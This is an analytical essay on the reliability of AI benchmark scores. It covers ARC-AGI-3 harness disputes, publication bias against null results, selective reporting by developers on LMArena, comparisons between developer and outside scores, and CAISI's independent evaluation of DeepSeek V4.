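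### A common interface or each company's own settings

ARC Prize used one minimal harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also wanted to measure how well a model handles a new kind of problem, rather than how much human ingenuity went into the software around it. People can solve the games without a briefing or external tools, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve them with the standard harness.

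OpenAI objected that this interface was unlike anything its customers use. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and says a test should be run with the settings that best match real use. The comparison with humans arguably supports OpenAI, since human players remember their plans from one move to the next.

A common interface can also affect companies unequally. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. The standard harness has also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward, but ARC Prize did not retest six earlier models, because retesting them would have cost about $40,000.

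In reply to OpenAI's study, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said official scores should exclude harnesses built for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format. He would accept general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

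This rule works well here. It allows OpenAI's two settings and excludes any harness tuned to the public games. Amazon's harness is harder to classify because its toolkit is general, but the way it records the board and replays it to the model is not.

After testing Astra, ARC Prize decided to publish scores from both harnesses and label them. The standard score allows a comparison between models, and the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get. But ARC Prize's summary table still has only one ARC-AGI-3 column, with no harness named. It lists 99.95% for GPT-6, 30.16% for Opus 5 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, so a reader who looks only at the table will make the same unequal comparison as before.

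### Whose score was too low?

The table sorts the main comparisons by the games used and by who produced each score.

| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score | Games | Had the harness builders seen the games? | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, standard harness and OpenAI's settings | 13.3% | 38.3% | Public for both | They could have, but the settings are general | Developer improved on the official harness after release |
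| Opus 5, standard harness and AVO | 30.16% | 100% | Semi-private, then public | They had access | One outsider beat another |
| Opus 5, standard harness and Strands Agents | 30.16% | 99.95% | Semi-private, then public | They had access | One outsider beat another |
| Astra, standard harness and Provider Adapter | 62.7% | 99.9% | Semi-private for both | No | Official harness fell short of the launch score |

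None of these comparisons shows a developer reporting a lower score than outside testers found. The 30.16% that NVIDIA and Amazon beat was ARC Prize's measurement of Opus 5, not Anthropic's claim. For the two OpenAI models, OpenAI reported higher scores than the outside testers did.

### The missing failed attempts

The results also can't show how often a new harness helps, because nobody knows how many people tried to build a better one. Users had submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games by the time ARC Prize published its human data, but many probably came from repeated runs or casual experiments. Wu found five published entries at 99% or above. That would be a success rate of 50% if ten teams had made a serious attempt, but only 1% if 500 had.

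ARC Prize mostly features the winners in what it publishes. When ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first milestone prize in its competition, it presented the top three entries. Its community leaderboard includes only what people choose to submit, and ARC Prize doesn't verify most of it.

Lower scores do appear in research papers, particularly those that compare designs. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested four harness designs with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the average scores ranged from 34% to 73% depending on the model and reasoning effort. *OPINE-World* lists two other harnesses at 20.54% and 38.06%. These results still count as gains, since models of that generation had scored below 1% with the standard harness on the semi-private games. Attempts that added nothing are much harder to find. Wu reports something close, a set of stricter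 rules for the agent that lowered Kepler's score from 97.78% to 94.01%.

Four of the harnesses that Wu lists reached 100%, all with Opus 5 on the same 25 games. They are good evidence that the standard harness greatly understated what Opus 5 could do with tools. But they cover only one model on one benchmark, so counting them as four separate cases would exaggerate how often a published score is too low.

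## Why are dramatic gains published more often than null results?

The harnesses that worked on ARC-AGI-3 are well documented, but there is almost no record of the ones that failed. The same is probably true of other benchmarks, because an outside result becomes widely known only if someone chooses to test that model on that benchmark, finishes the test and writes it up, and other people find the result interesting enough to pass on. Large gains are more likely than null results to get through each of these steps. Shortfalls are less predictable, since a tester may discard a low score as a probable mistake or publish it and attract news coverage.

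### Which scores attract an attempt

Outsiders mostly try to beat scores that have room to rise, especially scores that look too low for the model. ARC-AGI-3 was an attractive target because every leading model scored below 1% at its launch and ARC Prize ran a competition on it. By contrast, they have little reason to spend weeks on a harness that might raise GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. So even if every team reported its result, the success rate among attempts would probably be higher than the share of all developer scores that are too low.

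Luck adds to this effect. Testers are more likely to retry a test when the score came out low by chance, and the second score will on average be higher even if the new set-up makes no difference.

Many other scores probably never get an outside test. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The count doesn't show which benchmarks outsiders run, but a benchmark that one company has used once gives an outsider little to compare against.

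### When a team stops trying

A team can stop and publish if it gets a large gain early. If it gets no gain, it can try something else or give up, and both of those choices distort the published record.

Running many comparisons makes a false success likely. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) considers a researcher who runs N comparisons and reports the best. If each has a probability α of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − α)^N. At the usual 5% level, a team that tries 14 useless changes to a prompt has a 51% chance of finding a "significant" gain.

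Asking for results on more benchmarks doesn't solve the problem if the team can leave some out. Komiyama and Maehara compared two standard methods on 66 real datasets. One method did better on most of them, but they could make the other look better by choosing which datasets to report.

When a team gives up, its null result shows only that the effort it made was not enough. For example, if Palisade Research had stopped at the basic harness on InterCode-CTF, it would have reported just over half as many solved tasks for GPT-4o as it eventually did.

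### Who writes up a null result?

The best measurement of how results affect publication comes from social science. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments from a program funded by the US National Science Foundation. The program reviews each proposal before collecting data and keeps an archive of its studies, so unpublished studies can be counted too. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results.

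Null results went unpublished mostly because researchers never wrote them up. This happened to 65% of null results, compared with about 5% of strong ones. Once researchers had written up a study, its result made little difference to whether it was published. By these figures, journals and books published roughly 57% of the written-up null results and 63% of the written-up strong ones.

Franco and colleagues also received detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, and nine gave it a lower priority than other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

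Anyone can post an AI benchmark result on a blog without an editor's approval, so null results about AI models would come out freely if editors were the main obstacle. Easy publishing will help only a little if researchers themselves lose interest in null results.

### Why shortfalls get uneven treatment

A tester who gets a surprisingly low score has good reason to suspect the test. For example, hosting faults and missing tools caused gpt-oss-120b's low scores. If the tester finds and fixes such a fault, the new score matches the developer's, which leaves little to report. If the tester can't find a fault, staying silent is safer than accusing a large company of publishing a false number.

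A large shortfall at a famous company attracts attention. Epoch AI's score of 10% for o3 got press coverage because OpenAI had announced 25%, and a result of 24% would have got much less. In other fields, researchers who repeat a study also have a career reason to find that it fails. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan et al., 2019) points out that top journals have published failures to reproduce important findings, while successful repeats get much less attention.

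In *Publication Biases in Replication Studies*, Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto (2020) tried to measure "gotcha bias", the tendency to publish replications more often when they contradict the original study. They showed political science professors descriptions of hypothetical studies and found this bias, along with a bias against publishing replications at all. Both were notably smaller than the ordinary bias against null results. Because the evidence comes from what professors said about hypothetical studies, it is only a rough guide to what an AI company's rivals or critics would do.

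Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Position* for publishing more negative results, judge that machine learning researchers publish fewer papers about new methods that didn't work than about well-known methods that did worse than expected. An outsider's failed harness is an example of the first kind of result, and a score below a developer's claim is an example of the second. If they are right, shortfalls should be easier to find than null results. Outside routine testing, scores that match a developer's claim may be the hardest to find, because they neither embarrass anyone nor promote a product.

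### Who repeats the result?

Others can build on a harness that worked, as NVIDIA did when it took parts of its interface from *VISTA*. A null result gives them less to use, partly because its cause is often unclear. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) divides failures into flawed attempts, sound tests of an idea that doesn't work, and cases that could be either. A harness that adds nothing often belongs in the last group, because the model may already have been performing as well as it could, or the builder may have made a coding mistake.

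New models arrive every few months, which also discourages replication. By the time a second team could check a null result, few people may still care about the model.

### How large the distortion is in other fields

Some psychology journals offer Registered Reports, which they review and decide whether to publish based on the study's plan, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible cause is that the format reduces selective publication and false positives, though researchers may also choose it for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the difference.

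The closest parallel to benchmark reruns is research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. These papers compare the speed of a new method with that of a standard one, much as an outsider compares a new harness with a published score. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 such papers, of which 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method. Sixty of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast but rough machine-learning solution with a slow and precise standard one, and others used an inefficient standard method. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, the standard method did better in seven.

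McGreivy and Hakim also measured what researchers leave out. They took 60 papers on a type of neural network that specialists know is slower than standard methods, and counted how many mentioned speed in the abstract. Only 8% did, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods. Some researchers in the first group may have cared more about other qualities than speed. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting but not proof, though a tenfold difference is hard to explain without such bias.

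Nobody seems to have counted the unreported attempts to beat a published AI score, so these percentages can't be applied to benchmark reruns. The bias toward publishing dramatic results is probably much weaker for testers such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which run new models on standard sets of benchmarks and post the scores whatever the result. It may be stronger than in psychology for companies that sell harnesses, because they have little reason to announce that their harness adds nothing.

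Weak baselines also appear in AI benchmarking. NVIDIA and Amazon compared their ARC-AGI-3 results with a score from a harness with no tools. Opus 5 scored 96.2% with a minimal coding set-up, and an elaborate harness improves on that by about 4 points.

### What chance can and cannot produce

Suppose 20 teams each test a change that has no real effect, and the random error in the measured gain is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of 20 such errors is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest team would measure an average gain of about 5.6 points. Each team has a 4.8% chance of measuring a gain above 5 points, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.952^20, or about 62%. If only the luckiest team publishes, readers see its gain but not the other 19 results.

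| Teams testing a useless change | Expected best gain (points) | Chance that at least one gain exceeds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 22% |
| 20 | 5.6 | 62% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | Almost 100% |

A simple check is to have the winning team rerun its test. Since the change does nothing, the expected gain on the second run is zero.

The distortion is worse on small benchmarks, where the error is larger. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a model that scores 85% has a standard error of 6.5 points for a single run. If the gain has a similar error, the best of 20 useless changes would appear to add about 12 points. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, describe this pattern in studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. Published accuracy tends to fall as the number of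 patients rises, although more data should make a model better. They attribute this to models fitted too closely to small datasets and to researchers publishing only results above some threshold.

But noise can't explain the largest gains. NVIDIA's score of 100% with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 is 70 points above ARC Prize's score, which is 23 times the error if the error is 3 points. Even if a million teams tested useless changes, the best gain would be only about 15 points. With only 25 games, the error could be as large as 9 points, but the best gain would still be only about 45 points.

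Selective publication mainly affects how common gains of this size seem. Suppose 100 teams try to improve a model's score and five get a real gain of 70 points. If all five publish and only one in 20 of the others does, the public record will contain about five gains and five null results. Readers would conclude that half of such attempts succeed, when the true figure is 5%. With the publication rates that Franco and colleagues found for strong and null results, the record would contain three gains and 19 null results, an apparent success rate of 14%. To work out the true rate from the record, readers therefore need an estimate of how likely each kind of result is to be published.

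### Null results that did come out

In one of the clearest published null results, METR found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's own harnesses. To allow for chance, METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them, about as often as not. Codex did so in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse than METR's harnesses.

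METR's checks make the result more convincing. METR looked for technical faults in tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harness, and rescored some correct answers that the grading software had rejected. Checking only those low scores favored Claude Code and Codex, but they still didn't beat METR's harness. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, in case the original limit had held it back, and the preliminary result barely changed.

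Criticism of METR's method helps explain why it published this null result. People had told METR that its results must be too low because it didn't use the companies' own tools, and the null result countered that claim. METR gave its earlier null results less prominence, mentioning in a single footnote that trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement. A commenter who appears to work at METR said, in a discussion of the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, that METR had also tried other harnesses from the research literature.

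*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares several programming harnesses on two models. Within each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Small differences between these harnesses remain possible, because an uncertainty interval that includes zero can also include a useful gain. The paper's more striking result is that the choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A study that reported only the success rates might have been harder to publish.

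The Wharton School's Generative AI Labs has published several null results on prompts. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that being polite to a model sometimes raised and sometimes lowered its performance, with no easy way to predict which. A later report in the series, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that threatening a model or offering it a tip made no meaningful difference on difficult benchmarks. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, a third study found that telling models to act as experts, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often recommend, brought no consistent gain across six models on graduate-level questions.

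These reports also suggest how such tricks become popular. The choice of prompt could dramatically change performance on an individual question, even when it hardly changed the average over a whole benchmark. A user who tries a threat on a few questions and sees the answers improve is more likely to share the result than one who sees no change.

The METR and Wharton studies tested something that many people already believed, which made a null result interesting. A failed attempt with an unknown harness doesn't attract the same interest. Published null results therefore probably overrepresent famous tools and popular tricks, and can't be used to infer what the unpublished ones found.

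### Developers choose among their scores too

When outsiders publish selectively, developers' scores seem to be too low more often than they are. When a company publishes the best of several results, its score is instead likely to be too high, because it reflects some good luck as well as the model's ability.

The most detailed evidence concerns LMArena, the ranking on which Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick came second. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on about 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions under anonymous names, seen the ratings, and made only the best one public. It counted 27 versions from Meta, 10 from Google in early 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 including LMArena's separate ranking for models that handle images.

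To measure the benefit of testing several versions of a model, researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing many versions raised the best rating much more, though the paper gives two different figures, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20.

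LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It points out that the simulation's result depends on how much the researchers assumed the ratings would vary, and that the two ratings of the same model are within each other's margin of error. LMArena calculates that testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each would raise the best rating by about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

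A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on identical versions. Between evenly matched models, one rating point changes the expected win rate by about 0.14 percentage points. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 6 rating points. The highest of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high on average.

But companies usually test versions that differ, so choosing the best one brings a larger gain than it would with identical versions, and part of that gain is real. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the company releases the version that earned the score, but Meta did not do so with Maverick. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking, and LMArena depends on people trusting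 it.

LMArena, now called Arena, has addressed the role of luck in its scores but still lets companies keep test results secret. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may test several unreleased versions and get the results privately. If a company then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Without that, outsiders can't tell how many versions a company tried.

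Ordinary launch tables aren't updated with new votes, so any luck in a best-of-several score stays in the published number. Developers also choose which benchmarks to show. Baack and colleagues describe the highlighted benchmarks as a curated subset that probably doesn't reflect everything a company runs internally. A developer can therefore leave out a weak result, and outsiders then have no published score to test. There is no reason to expect selection by developers and selection by outsiders to be the same size, so we can't assume they cancel out.

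### What registration and competitions can repair

Registering an attempt means publishing the plan before the first run. For a benchmark rerun, the plan would include the model version, the harness, the computing budget, the number of runs and the gain that would count as a success. If the team never reports a result, others can at least see that one is missing. They can also see if the team changes its target after seeing the scores.

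Evidence from psychology suggests that registering a study in advance reduces the share of positive results less than a promise to publish whatever the outcome. *Preregistration in practice* describes two comparisons. Positive results made up 64% of findings in registered studies and 79% in others in the first, and 48% and 66% in the second. These gaps of 15 and 18 points are much smaller than the 52 points that Scheel and colleagues found for Registered Reports, even though the registered groups included some Registered Reports. According to Karl and colleagues, registration has not caught on in machine learning, in part because the field moves quickly and researchers want to stay flexible.

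Registration is easier to game for benchmark reruns than for drug trials. A medical researcher would struggle to run a secret trial before registering the official one, but anyone with access to a model can try a harness overnight for a few dollars and register only if it works. An organization can reduce this risk by committing in advance to a fixed set of tests, as CAISI has done. Registration also can't fix a weak baseline, since a team can openly plan to compare its best harness with another team's worst, and it doesn't make the chosen models and benchmarks representative.

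Competitions that record every entry show how many failed and how many succeeded. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that funding agencies set up challenge problems for this purpose, with a clear test of success and either a standard baseline or none. But the winning score in a large competition still owes something to luck, because it is the best of many. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of contests on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, in which several winners' improvements were smaller than the noise in the test. Retesting the winner on new questions would remove most of that luck.

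A list of entries also doesn't show how many versions each team tried in private or, as with ARC-AGI-3's scorecards, which entries were serious attempts. Arena's rule for models that are already public is usefully stricter, in that Arena will not stop a test once it begins and publishes the score whatever the result.

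## What do comparisons that count every result show?

A few researchers chose a set of models or benchmarks and compared every developer score in it with an outside score, instead of looking for striking cases. The outside scores were lower on average, by 0.7 points for eight leading models on GPQA Diamond and by 5.0 points in a broader set of 194 pairs. Both averages depend heavily on which scores the researchers could pair.

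### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond score with the published one for the best model it had tested from each of eight companies. A negative gap means Epoch's score was lower.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | −1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | +0.2 | 3.2 |
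| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | −2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | −0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | +2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps between developers' scores and Epoch's is statistically significant. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores agree closely with its own and that systematic overstatement seems rare.

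However, the tests could reliably detect only large overstatements. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. A test with a standard error of 2.7 points would have detected a 5-point overstatement less than half the time and a 2-point overstatement about one time in nine.

Epoch also tested each model separately, which is a poor way to find a small bias that most companies share. The average gap would show it better, and Epoch's scores averaged 0.7 points below the published ones. But one of the eight published scores came from an outside tester, because Mistral had reported no GPQA result for Mistral Large. Mistral had endorsed that score, so Epoch used it. Mistral Large is also the only model on which Epoch's score was noticeably higher. Without it, Epoch's scores averaged 1.1 points below the published ones, and six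 of the seven remaining companies reported a higher score than Epoch found.

A standard test on those seven gaps gives a p-value of about 0.02, so there is probably a small bias, although seven gaps is a small sample. The average gap can be significant even though no single gap is, because the seven gaps are so similar. They vary much less than Epoch's standard errors would suggest, presumably because those errors include the variation from choosing different questions, while Epoch and the companies used the same 198. Reporting the best of several runs or settings could easily produce a bias of about a point, which would rarely matter to a customer.

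The choice of models and benchmark probably makes developers look more reliable than they are in general. A company's best model gets the most attention, and GPQA Diamond is one of the few benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in wide use, so a company should expect outsiders to check that score. Choosing each company's model by its score in Epoch's tests also slightly favors models that scored high by chance, which would hide some overstatement. A reproducible GPQA Diamond score also doesn't show that the other scores in a launch table are reliable. Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick is within one standard error of Epoch's, but the LMArena rating that Meta announced came from a different version of the model.

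### A 5-point difference across 194 pairs

Sam Donahue, a fellow at the AI safety research program SPAR, compared many more scores. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) presents 194 cases in which a developer and an outside tester scored the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). The difference between American and Chinese companies was not statistically significant, although SPAR's home page gives a p-value of 0.29 and Donahue's *About This Project* (2026) gives 0.13.

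The scores came from three collections. Artificial Analysis supplied its own test results, LLM Stats supplied figures from developers' papers and announcements, and Epoch AI supplied some of each. The collections use different names for the same models and benchmarks, so Donahue had a language model match them. Each pair of scores was then checked for whether the model, the benchmark and the test method were the same. Pairs that passed all three checks are "Gold", those with one uncertain answer are "Silver", and those with clearly different methods are "Bronze".

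The project's methodology page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, seems to contradict the main result, an average bias of 5.0 points. It gives the example of the model MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis, and calls this 0.2-point difference typical of the average bias. The 5.0-point figure appears on two other pages, once with an interval, so the sentence about MiMo-V2-Flash is probably a mistake.

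Most pairs could still differ very little. The width of the interval implies that the differences have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and SPAR describes them as skewed toward large overstatements. If three quarters of the pairs matched and the developer's score was 20 points higher in the rest, the average difference would also be 5 points. So the average doesn't justify subtracting 5 points from every launch score.

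SPAR plots the differences but doesn't state how often outsiders scored higher. If the differences followed a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 11, outsiders would have scored higher in about a third of the pairs. The real distribution is skewed, so this is only a rough guess.

SPAR also gives no average for the Gold pairs, which would be more useful than the overall figure. It describes its pairs as having passed the check on methods, but one of its tiers is for pairs that failed it, so it is unclear how many of the 194 used the same method. If the Gold pairs averaged close to zero, most of the 5 points would come from differences in set-up. If they also averaged 5, developers would have more of the gap to explain.

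Other problems could move the average in either direction. SPAR's own audit found 27 issues, and the serious ones included a tendency to select the reasoning versions of models, rough rules for putting scores on a common scale, and an arbitrary cutoff for outliers. The interval may also be too narrow because all 194 pairs come from 15 benchmarks, and an outside tester with a poor set-up for one benchmark would get low scores for many models at once.

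LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* compares developers' coding scores with outside evidence, including users' votes, for 49 models. The correlation is 0.79, so models with high claims usually do well in outside tests too. LLM Stats marks a model as "over-claiming" if its claims are higher than a line fitted to all the models would predict. The distances above and below such a line always cancel out, so some models would be marked as over-claiming even if every developer had understated its scores. The analysis can therefore rank developers against each other, but it can't show whether they overstate on average.

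### How few scores can be compared

All of these comparisons leave out most published scores, because they need both a developer score and an outside score for the same model and benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations. Just 180 combinations, fewer than 1 in 250, had both a developer score and an outside score.

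The picture is less bleak for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The data include 401 models with a score on it.

| Who scored the model on MMLU-Pro | Models |
|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 383 |
| Developer only | 6 |
| Both | 12 |

Only 3% of the models have both a developer score and an outside score, mainly because the data contain no developer score for hundreds of them. Of the 18 models that do have one, outsiders have tested 12. Some of the missing developer scores probably exist, since the collection relies on leaderboards and volunteers' contributions and isn't complete.

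When several organizations score the same model on the same measure, their results often differ. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such cases, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. That doesn't mean half of developers' claims fail, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, the count doesn't show whose score was higher, and some of the disagreements are between outsiders. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the data list Llama 3.2 at 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, neither of which developed the model.

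Some of the disagreements may also be matching errors. The researchers checked a sample of 200 benchmark names and found that their software had identified 77.4% correctly. GPT-5's entries for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, range from 84.7% at LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. LLM Stats mostly collects developers' own figures, so a careless count could record this as an outside test beating OpenAI's own score by 14 points. The two scores may just as well come from different settings or different versions of the test.

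Checking the settings is difficult because developers seldom publish them in a usable form. In the 180 combinations with scores from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the token limit, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them. This helps explain why Donahue needed a language model to judge whether two tests had used the same method.

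Developers could also arrange outside tests before a release and publish the results with their own. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that 8 included at least one third-party test. Language models read the reports and no human has checked their work, but two models working separately mostly agreed on this question. The share may be lower among all models with downloadable weights, because the sample leaves out those without a linked paper. Outsiders may have tested many of the other 32 models after their reports came out.

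In 22 of the same 40 reports, the developer copied at least some rival models' scores from other reports, which spreads any errors in those reports. In 8, the developer reran the rival models itself. Those reruns are also outside scores, but the company running them benefits when the rival does badly.

### Which benchmarks developers leave out

A launch table can mislead even if outsiders can reproduce every score in it. Suppose a new model has the same average score as a rival across 20 benchmarks, but the difference between them varies by benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the 10 benchmarks where its model does best against the rival, the model will appear to lead by about 4 points, and outsiders who rerun those 10 will find the same lead.

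Developers publish only a small share of the scores they could. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only 10.3% of the possible combinations. Artificial Analysis, which chooses its own tests, has scores for 64.2% of the combinations of 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks. Baack and colleagues found that 27 of the 139 releases they studied highlighted no benchmarks.

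A missing score doesn't necessarily mean a bad result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic report no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The best models score so high on these older tests that the results no longer separate them. But the paper also warns that a developer may drop a benchmark for strategic or cost reasons, and readers usually can't tell why.

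An outsider can avoid selective reporting by choosing a set of benchmarks before testing any model and then reporting every result. Neither the developer's choice of flattering tests nor any temptation for the outsider to pick unflattering ones afterward then affects the outcome.

### DeepSeek V4 on tests that DeepSeek didn't choose

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) first reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score to check that its copy of the model worked properly. It then ran a set of benchmarks it had committed to in advance. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's set, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

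CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Estimating the difficulties lets CAISI compare models that attempted different tasks. A 200-point lead on CAISI's scale triples the odds of solving any given task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, then the best public American model, scored 1260. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

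The individual results show where V4 fell behind Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench (translating software) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
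| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |

V4's deficit comes almost entirely from the puzzles, PortBench and the hacking test. V4 averaged 0.7 points ahead on the other six benchmarks. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and the puzzles and the hacking test are each the only listed benchmark in their area. If that weighting applies to these nine benchmarks, those two and PortBench together make up half the total weight. A different choice of areas could shorten the estimated lag by several months. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking tasks and estimated V4's results on the rest.

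It is reasonable to give those three tests a lot of weight, though, because both models score 90% or more on GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher on them. The puzzles and PortBench are also not public, so a developer can't have trained its model on the answers.

CAISI's set-up may still have favored the American models. It used the same generic harness and token limits for every model on its programming and hacking tests. The harness may also have put GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, at a disadvantage. Outsiders can't check for this on PortBench while CAISI keeps the test private. But the harness probably doesn't explain the 17-point deficit on the puzzles, which don't require a model to operate software.

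A fairer objection is that the two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's benchmark table, not DeepSeek's own claim. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's technical paper puts V4 about three to six months behind the best models and compares its reasoning to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes the same admission and adds that the distance "feels further". DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates therefore differ by two to five months, not six. On its own, DeepSeek's benchmark table gives a better impression of V4 than DeepSeek's text does.

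CAISI's chart of the difference was also selective. Alongside the benchmarks from DeepSeek's report, it included only the benchmarks from CAISI's own set on which V4 trails the American models. CAISI's full table includes the mathematics tests on which V4 beat Opus 4.6, and its eight-month estimate doesn't depend on the chart. But a reader who saw only the chart would get an exaggerated picture, as would a reader of DeepSeek's table.

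Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks in its own index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. That average covers several years of models and doesn't measure V4 itself, but it makes CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag more plausible than a lag of two months.

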